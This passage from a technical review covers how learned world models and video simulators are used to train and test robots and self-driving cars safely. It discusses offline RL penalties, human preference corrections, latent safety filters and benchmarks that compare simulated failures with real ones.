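Both ideas remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends an imagined trajectory when it leaves the data, much as MOReL does, but gives a reward of zero from then on instead of a large penalty. This deters the agent only if it expects a total reward above zero from staying within the data. A canal robot that loses 1 point of reward for every 10 metres it travels, and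 has no delivery within reach, would score higher by leaving the data.

### Asking people which prediction is realistic

RENEW corrects the dynamics model instead of avoiding the places where it is inaccurate. People see two clips generated by the model and say which is more physically realistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of two routes through a maze, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three because the agent passes through a wall. Someone asked which route is better may choose the short one, which teaches the reward model to favour the error, but someone asked which is more realistic will reject it. The same error could be rewarded in ReQueST if a person sees the canal robot deliver a parcel by rolling across the water and labels the delivery good.

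RENEW uses Christiano and colleagues' preference formula, but replaces a clip's total predicted reward with its log-likelihood under the dynamics model:

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat{\mathcal{T}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Training on the answers makes realistic transitions more likely under the model and unrealistic ones less likely. To reduce the number of labels needed, RENEW focuses on states where an ensemble of three dynamics models disagrees. It generates several candidate next states from each of these states, and checks for disagreement again after each round of answers and retraining. Each clip lasts one step, so that errors from longer predictions do not distort the comparison.

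In small mazes, Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained each model on 500 recorded transitions, then used 1,600 comparisons. In a 10-by-10 maze, the share of transitions predicted correctly rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, or to 93.2% when the starting states for the comparisons were chosen at random. In a 20-by-20 maze, it rose from 87.9% to 94.9%. If the remaining errors were spread evenly, a 20-step route through the larger maze would include a wrong prediction about 65% of the time, and a planner would tend to favour routes that the errors make look good. The experiments measured prediction error and uncertainty, but did not test whether a planner stopped exploiting the model.

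RENEW is suited to repairing a model that is already mostly right, because models learn dynamics slowly from comparisons. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a model trained from scratch needed a million comparisons to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured roughly seven seconds per comparison for their own comparisons. At that rate, 1,600 comparisons would take about three hours, and a million would take about a year of full-time work.

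A program gave all the answers by measuring which prediction was closer to the truth. People have to judge by eye, and *GroundedDream* (2026) points out that a convincing clip may still be wrong about whether a robot's grasp holds. Bhamidipaty and colleagues target only obvious errors, such as objects that pass through walls. People would probably not notice that the model underestimates the canal robot's stopping distance on wet stone by a metre, an error that could also put the robot in the water.

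The model also generates the candidates. If the model cannot generate a picture of the robot in the water, the person can only choose between two wrong predictions. The person's answers may make rolling across the water less likely, but they don't show what happens instead.

### Recording what is missing

The most direct remedy is to record more real behaviour where the model lacks data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) therefore adds runs of the updated policy to the simulator's training data, and the retrained simulator can show failures when given wrong actions. But those runs take place in the real environment, with a policy trained on the simulator's earlier mistakes.

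The choice of what to record makes a large difference. In the simulated block-pushing task with 0.5% unusual clips, Kim and colleagues added 300 new clips. Recording the actions that were missing from the data reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Recording where the model was most uncertain reduced it only to 0.38, no better than adding more of the usual behaviour. This result is a concern for MOReL, MOPO and RENEW, which all rely on the model's own uncertainty, because a model can be confidently wrong about things it has never seen.

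New data also reduced regret more than pessimism did in this study. Across four tasks, new data lowered average regret from 0.69 to 0.44. Planners that used the same new clips and also judged each action pessimistically had an average regret between 0.43 and 0.50. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of pessimism, because the ordinary planner already favoured commonly recorded actions. Pessimism could also have improved the rare, worst outcomes without much effect on average regret.

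The rule that worked best is the most dangerous one to apply to recordings of careful drivers. Kim and colleagues set a minimum share of the recordings that each action should have in a given situation. This share is $1/(kM)$, where $k$ is the number of possible actions and $M$ limits how underrepresented an action may be. If the driver takes the action in an estimated share $q$ of the recordings there, the number of missing clips is

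$$n \times \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{kM} - q\right),$$

where $n$ is the total number of clips. With 10,000 clips, ten actions and $M = 20$, an action that the driver never took is 50 clips short. At the edge of the canal, that action is driving into the water. The rule would give it the highest priority, even if the model already predicted a bad result.

Engineers can reduce this burden by starting with small changes. Xu and colleagues varied how severely they altered each demonstration, and engineers could do the same with the canal robot by first steering it slightly closer to the edge, at low speed and on a rope. *WorldGuide* (2026) trains its world model on deliberately disturbed runs in a simulator and on the failures of half-trained policies, whose mistakes lie closer to the boundary between success and failure.

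### When to avoid and when to ask

Avoiding states unlike the recorded data is safer than relying on a person to check imagined clips when an accident would be irreparable and the recorded behaviour already completes the task. If the planner is too cautious, the robot takes a longer route or stands still, so it makes fewer deliveries but isn't lost. If the person overlooks an error in a clip, the robot may drive into the canal.

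Caution is little help once the agent is already somewhere unfamiliar. If someone sets the canal robot down on the far bank, where nobody has recorded any data, every plan leads straight to HALT and gets the same low score, so the planner cannot rank braking above accelerating. ReQueST's navigation task posed this kind of problem because the test began in the opposite corner from the demonstrations. Imagining such states and asking about them in advance works better here, as long as the dynamics model still predicts them reasonably well.

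Engineers can also combine the two by treating "unsafe" and "safe" labels differently. If a person labels an imagined clip unsafe, the agent can avoid that behaviour immediately, and if the clip was unrealistic, the agent has usually lost only an option. A "safe" label is reliable only if the prediction was right, so it should not by itself permit the agent to try unfamiliar behaviour. A few slow, supervised crossings of the footbridge would provide the missing evidence at little risk. Nobody needs to collect evidence about the water, because the robot never has to go there.

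## Evidence from physical robots and large learned simulators

Outside games and mazes, engineers have mostly used learned simulators in two ways. Some robots use a small simulator to check each action before carrying it out. Companies use large video models to test finished policies in situations too dangerous to stage. Both uses depend on what the simulator's training recordings contained, including whether they showed failures, and on who or what labeled the danger.

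### Checking each action before the robot takes it

A *safety filter* sits between a robot's ordinary policy and its motors. It lets through actions that it predicts to be safe and replaces the others. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that works from camera images. A world model predicts the latent code $z'$ that follows from code $z$ and action $a$. A failure classifier $\ell(z)$ gives a positive score to safe states and a negative one to failures. The third part is a safety value function,

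$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a} V(z')\Big\},$$

which is the lowest score the robot will meet from now on if it acts as safely as it can.

Suppose $\ell$ is the canal robot's distance from the water in metres, negative beyond the edge. The robot is moving towards the water at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop. At 3 metres from the edge it can stop with a metre to spare, so $V$ is 1. At 1.5 metres $\ell$ is still positive, but $V$ is −0.5 because the robot can no longer avoid the water. The states with a negative $V$ make up the backward reachable tube. Here the tube comes from labelled failures and a dynamics model instead of an expert's behaviour.

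Unlike the sum of rewards in ReQueST's planner, the minimum does not let good steps make up for an unsafe one.

When the ordinary policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state and looks up its value. If the value is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise a safety policy, trained to maximize $V$, takes over. Nakamura and colleagues train $V$ and the safety policy entirely inside the world model, so the robot does not have to fail again while it learns them. But their classifier needs labeled images of real accidents, whereas with ReQueST, a person can label accidents that never happened.

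The first test of the filter used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because the correct answer can be computed there. With 2,000 random recordings, the filter wrongly classed 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The learned safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where a perfect controller could. When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This made it too cautious, which is less harmful than classing unsafe states as safe.

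### A bag of sweets and a wooden tower

In the main hardware test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 of random actions, 150 in which a person lifted the bag safely, and 150 in which sweets spilled. They labelled the visible failures by hand.

To get a reliably bad policy, the researchers trained one on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. When the bag was open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate with the filter is about 8% to 55%. The filter did not interfere with a second policy that already lifted the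 bag properly.

The same filter still worked when Nakamura and colleagues changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and held sweets of a different weight. They suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as bags, but that the dynamics model had no basis for predicting how they would move. They state as a limitation that the filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the model needs some unsafe data.

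Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tried to reduce this dependence. They give an example of what goes wrong without unsafe data. When a simulated car drove into a forbidden region that no recording had entered, the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe place. Their filter therefore treats unfamiliar transitions as failures too, by replacing the classifier's score with

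$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $u$ measures how much an ensemble of predictors disagrees about the transition, $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ a positive constant. Once $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the score is negative whatever the classifier's output. This resembles the HALT state in MOReL, but the filter also looks ahead for a way to avoid getting there.

The threshold strongly affects how many unsafe states the filter detects. In a test where none of the 1,000 recordings entered the unsafe region, the filter detected 95% of unsafe states, but raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. Seo and colleagues set the threshold with *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out recordings to find a level that familiar transitions rarely exceed. This guarantee limits false alarms about familiar behaviour, but not how often the filter misses an unfamiliar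 danger.

One simulated experiment compared recordings with and without failures. A robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one, starting from 1,000 random positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Labelled failures, no uncertainty | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Successful recordings only, with uncertainty | 28% | 71% | 1% |
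| Labelled failures and uncertainty | 20% | 72% | 8% |

Successful recordings were about as useful here as labelled failures, since the two-point difference could be due to chance. Combining labelled failures with the uncertainty measure worked clearly better than either alone. This result is less favourable to safe demonstrations than that of Rahtz and colleagues, who found that discarding all the accidents made no significant difference. In their experiment, though, people had labelled the approach to the edge as bad, whereas the filter trained on successes had no labels for stacks that were about to fall.

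Seo and colleagues tested a physical robot arm on Jenga, a game in which a player takes a block out of a wooden tower and puts it on top. Their 720 recordings consisted of 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random runs that never touched the tower. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, and it fell less often with the new filter than with the earlier one.

In both hardware tasks, about one recording in eight showed a failure. The researchers could accept this many failures because a fall does little damage to sweets and wooden blocks. For a robot that works beside water or people, a similar failure rate would mean dozens of real accidents.

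### Errors that the ensemble does not notice

A filter that relies on ensemble disagreement fails when every member makes the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026) deliberately produced this failure in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car travelled 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low everywhere, and the cars using earlier filters, including the one by Seo and colleagues, hit an obstacle.

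Their own filter measures the error directly. After each step it compares the predicted code with the one the encoder computes from the new camera image. Recent errors determine a radius $q$, and the filter uses the worst value within that distance of its next prediction:

$$\bar{V} = \min_{\|z - \hat{z}_{t+1}\| \le q} V(z).$$

When the predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery zone, the prediction errors grew, so the radius widened and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal report significantly fewer failures than with earlier filters, both in simulation and on hardware. All the world models they compared had learned from recordings of both failures and successes.

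The method can adjust only after a prediction has been wrong. If the canal path is icy for its whole length, the robot will detect within a few steps that it is sliding further than predicted and will keep away from the edge. If the only ice is at the edge, the first error may occur as the robot slides into the water. The method's mathematical guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With a target of 10%, the error may exceed the radius in one step out of ten, and those could be the steps beside the water.

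A filter can also fail because the latent code omits information about the danger. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state may share one code, as a dry path and a path with thin ice might. The filter must then treat them alike, so if engineers adjust it to rarely accept a failure, it will reject the dry path too. The paper compares three places to use the safety labels: in a classifier added to a finished world model, in the training of the world model itself, or in a separate encoder trained only on those labels. The last two can make the code keep a detail that matters for safety but changes few pixels, though only for dangers that somebody has labelled.

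*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) extends the approach from fixed arms to a walking humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. It applies the approach to obstacle avoidance and fine-tunes the camera-based filter for the real robot.

### Replacing the person who labels

Labelling every recorded frame by hand takes time, and a new safety rule normally requires new labels and a new filter. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that takes the rule in words, such as an instruction to avoid certain objects. In simulated tasks, including wiping a table and stacking blocks, the filter reduced violations and transferred partly to rules it had not seen in training.

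A person or a program still has to identify which states break a rule. Tabbara and colleagues propose using a vision-language model, which takes a camera image and the rule and classifies whether the image shows a failure. They evaluated eleven such models on images from a set of 5,000 simulated trajectories, of which 88.6% contained at least one violation. Such a set is easy to produce in a simulator. The rule has to exist before the model can apply it, so this method saves labour on known dangers but does not help discover new ones.

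Reward models for robots have a similar gap in their data. According to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), they learn mostly from successful demonstrations and artificial failures, and larger models do not score much better than smaller ones. The survey recommends training on real failures labelled by cause. *Position* (2026) likewise argues that good robot reward models need data on bad behaviour.

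### Video models as a place to test robots

Large video models are another source of knowledge about danger, because their training videos show far more of the world than any one robot has recorded. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used one to test robot policies. They started with Veo 2, which generates video from text, and trained it further on robot recordings. Given an image of the scene and a sequence of planned arm positions, the adapted model generates what the robot's four cameras would see. The policy being tested receives these images and chooses its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds.

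The simulator was compared with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks with a two-armed robot. People watched the generated videos and marked each as a success or a failure. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, although the success rates in simulation were lower than the real ones.

The researchers then changed the scenes with an image editor, for example by adding a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table. The best policy's predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across four kinds of change. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble.

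Choromanski and colleagues used the same editing to test for danger. They generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, then used a language model to screen out unsuitable ones. They wanted scenes where nobody could tell from the first image and the instruction alone whether the robot would do harm. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the researchers repeated these scenes with real props, the robot behaved as predicted.

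This check shows that some predicted dangers were real, but not how often the simulator predicts a harmless run when the real robot would hurt someone. The paper also gives no rate of agreement for the unsafe scenes. Measuring missed dangers would require running the real robot in scenes that had looked safe in the simulator, with props in place of people, and counting the runs that turned out to be dangerous.

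In both examples, the model only had to predict where the gripper would go, and people recognised that an injury or a broken screen could follow. Predicting the approach accurately was also enough for the labelled strip in Rahtz and colleagues' arena. The simulator is weaker where the outcome depends on contact. It had trouble with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

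Less is known about the role of failures in its training. Choromanski and colleagues describe the robot recordings as covering a broad range of skills and scenes, but do not say whether the recordings included accidents. Google had also filtered unsafe content out of the videos used for the base model, which may have removed some scenes of people getting hurt.

### Driving simulators

Carmakers and robotaxi companies have the strongest reason to simulate accidents. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive 3D worlds. Waymo adapted it to produce both camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements its cars use. Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own recordings, but Genie 3 was trained more widely, so engineers can generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a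 tornado or an elephant on the road. They can also replay a recorded drive with a different action to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

Waymo illustrates this with videos but gives no figures on how closely the simulated outcomes match real ones. A video of a realistic elephant does not show that the model can predict how an elephant reacts to a car. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, claims slightly more. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that early studies of Wayve's GAIA-3 model found that simulated tests closely mirrored real driving.

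*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) ranks six versions of a driving policy by two dangerous behaviours, hazardous lane changes and late braking, first in the simulator and then in real vehicles. The rankings matched, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The minus signs presumably mean that one score rises with safety and the other with danger. With only six policies, a measured correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

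Another test isolates image quality. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) passes real camera frames through its simulation and compares the plans a driving system makes from the originals and the copies. The decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames. The planner makes a new decision about every half second, so a 1% disagreement rate means roughly one disagreement per minute of driving. The comparison also starts from real frames, so it does not include errors in predicting what other road users do next. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares its generated driving scenes with those from a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, which does not show how well either one matches real driving.

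### Simulated failures compared with real ones

Most validation studies test whether a simulator ranks policies correctly, and the best simulators do so very well. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real robot evaluations. But these evaluations measure progress on a task, and safety depends on the runs that go wrong. A simulator can predict the overall score accurately and still mispredict those runs.

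In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven world models. They ran the same policies in each model and in a reference environment, and experts classified the failures. Their main results use a conventional physics simulator as the reference, so they could repeat 5,000 runs under controlled conditions.

The best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference, but for the stage at which policies failed, the correlation was only 0.052. Repeating the reference runs gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903, so chance does not explain the gap. In one task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size, and 66% of runs failed when it tried to grasp the small block. In one world model, only 6% of failures occurred there and 46% occurred later, when the robot set the block down, so an engineer who relied on that model would have tried to fix the wrong movement.

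The most worrying result for safety is that world models usually underestimated drops in reliability near the border between success and failure. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a small change made a policy much less reliable. The world models underestimated the drop in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

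If a simulator turns the sudden drop at a canal's edge into a gentle slope, a robot near the water will appear only slightly less reliable when it is about to fall in.

These results are much worse than the correlation of 0.989, partly because the models, policies and tasks differ. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that agreement depends on which policies the researchers test, and that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank others. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a brief for policymakers, concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

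One response is to make the simulator pessimistic. *StressDream* (2026) keeps the robot's actions fixed and steers the video model towards worse outcomes, whereas ReQueST's lowest-reward queries search for bad actions. The paper checks the results against recorded failures and counts how often the steered model predicts failure for a run that succeeded. According to the paper, many of those runs were risky but happened to turn out well. That is plausible for a robot that carried a cup along the edge of a table, but it makes false alarms hard to count.

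There is also some evidence that large models can generate failures missing from a robot's own recordings. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) fine-tuned a video model only on successful demonstrations, and the model still generated realistic failures, such as an arm that stopped short of its target. It may have learned about such failures before the fine-tuning. But an arm that stops short moves much like one that succeeds, so this is weaker evidence that large models can generate events with different physics, such as a robot hitting the water.

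### Testing a policy and teaching it what is dangerous

In the Veo study, a person judged the simulated behaviour of a finished policy, whereas ReQueST uses such judgements to train a reward model. A simulator error during testing makes the result wrong for a policy that was not trained to exploit it, but during training the agent may learn to rely on the error. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a policy cannot be certified using only the model it was trained on, because training has already adapted the policy to the errors that a test would have to find.

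Companies both train and test policies in these simulators. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo uses its generated worlds to train its driving system on rare cases. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* includes a stage of training inside the world model. Practising in a simulated emergency is different from using people's labels to learn which simulated events are emergencies. Waymo's own description mentions neither danger labels nor a reward model.

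*SafeDojo* (2026) comes closer. It trains a robot policy on frames generated by a learned model. One network scores progress on the task, and another predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the next eight steps, which the training treats as a safety cost. The collision labels come from automatic checks in a conventional simulator, so code already defined what counted as unsafe, and the recordings included simulated collisions, which harmed nothing.

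Kazantzidis and colleagues use people's judgements of imagined danger, but in a racing game. There appears to be no public documentation of a deployed system whose reward model was trained on people's labels of imagined danger. The most similar systems are the physical robots with safety filters, but their classifiers were trained on failures that actually happened.
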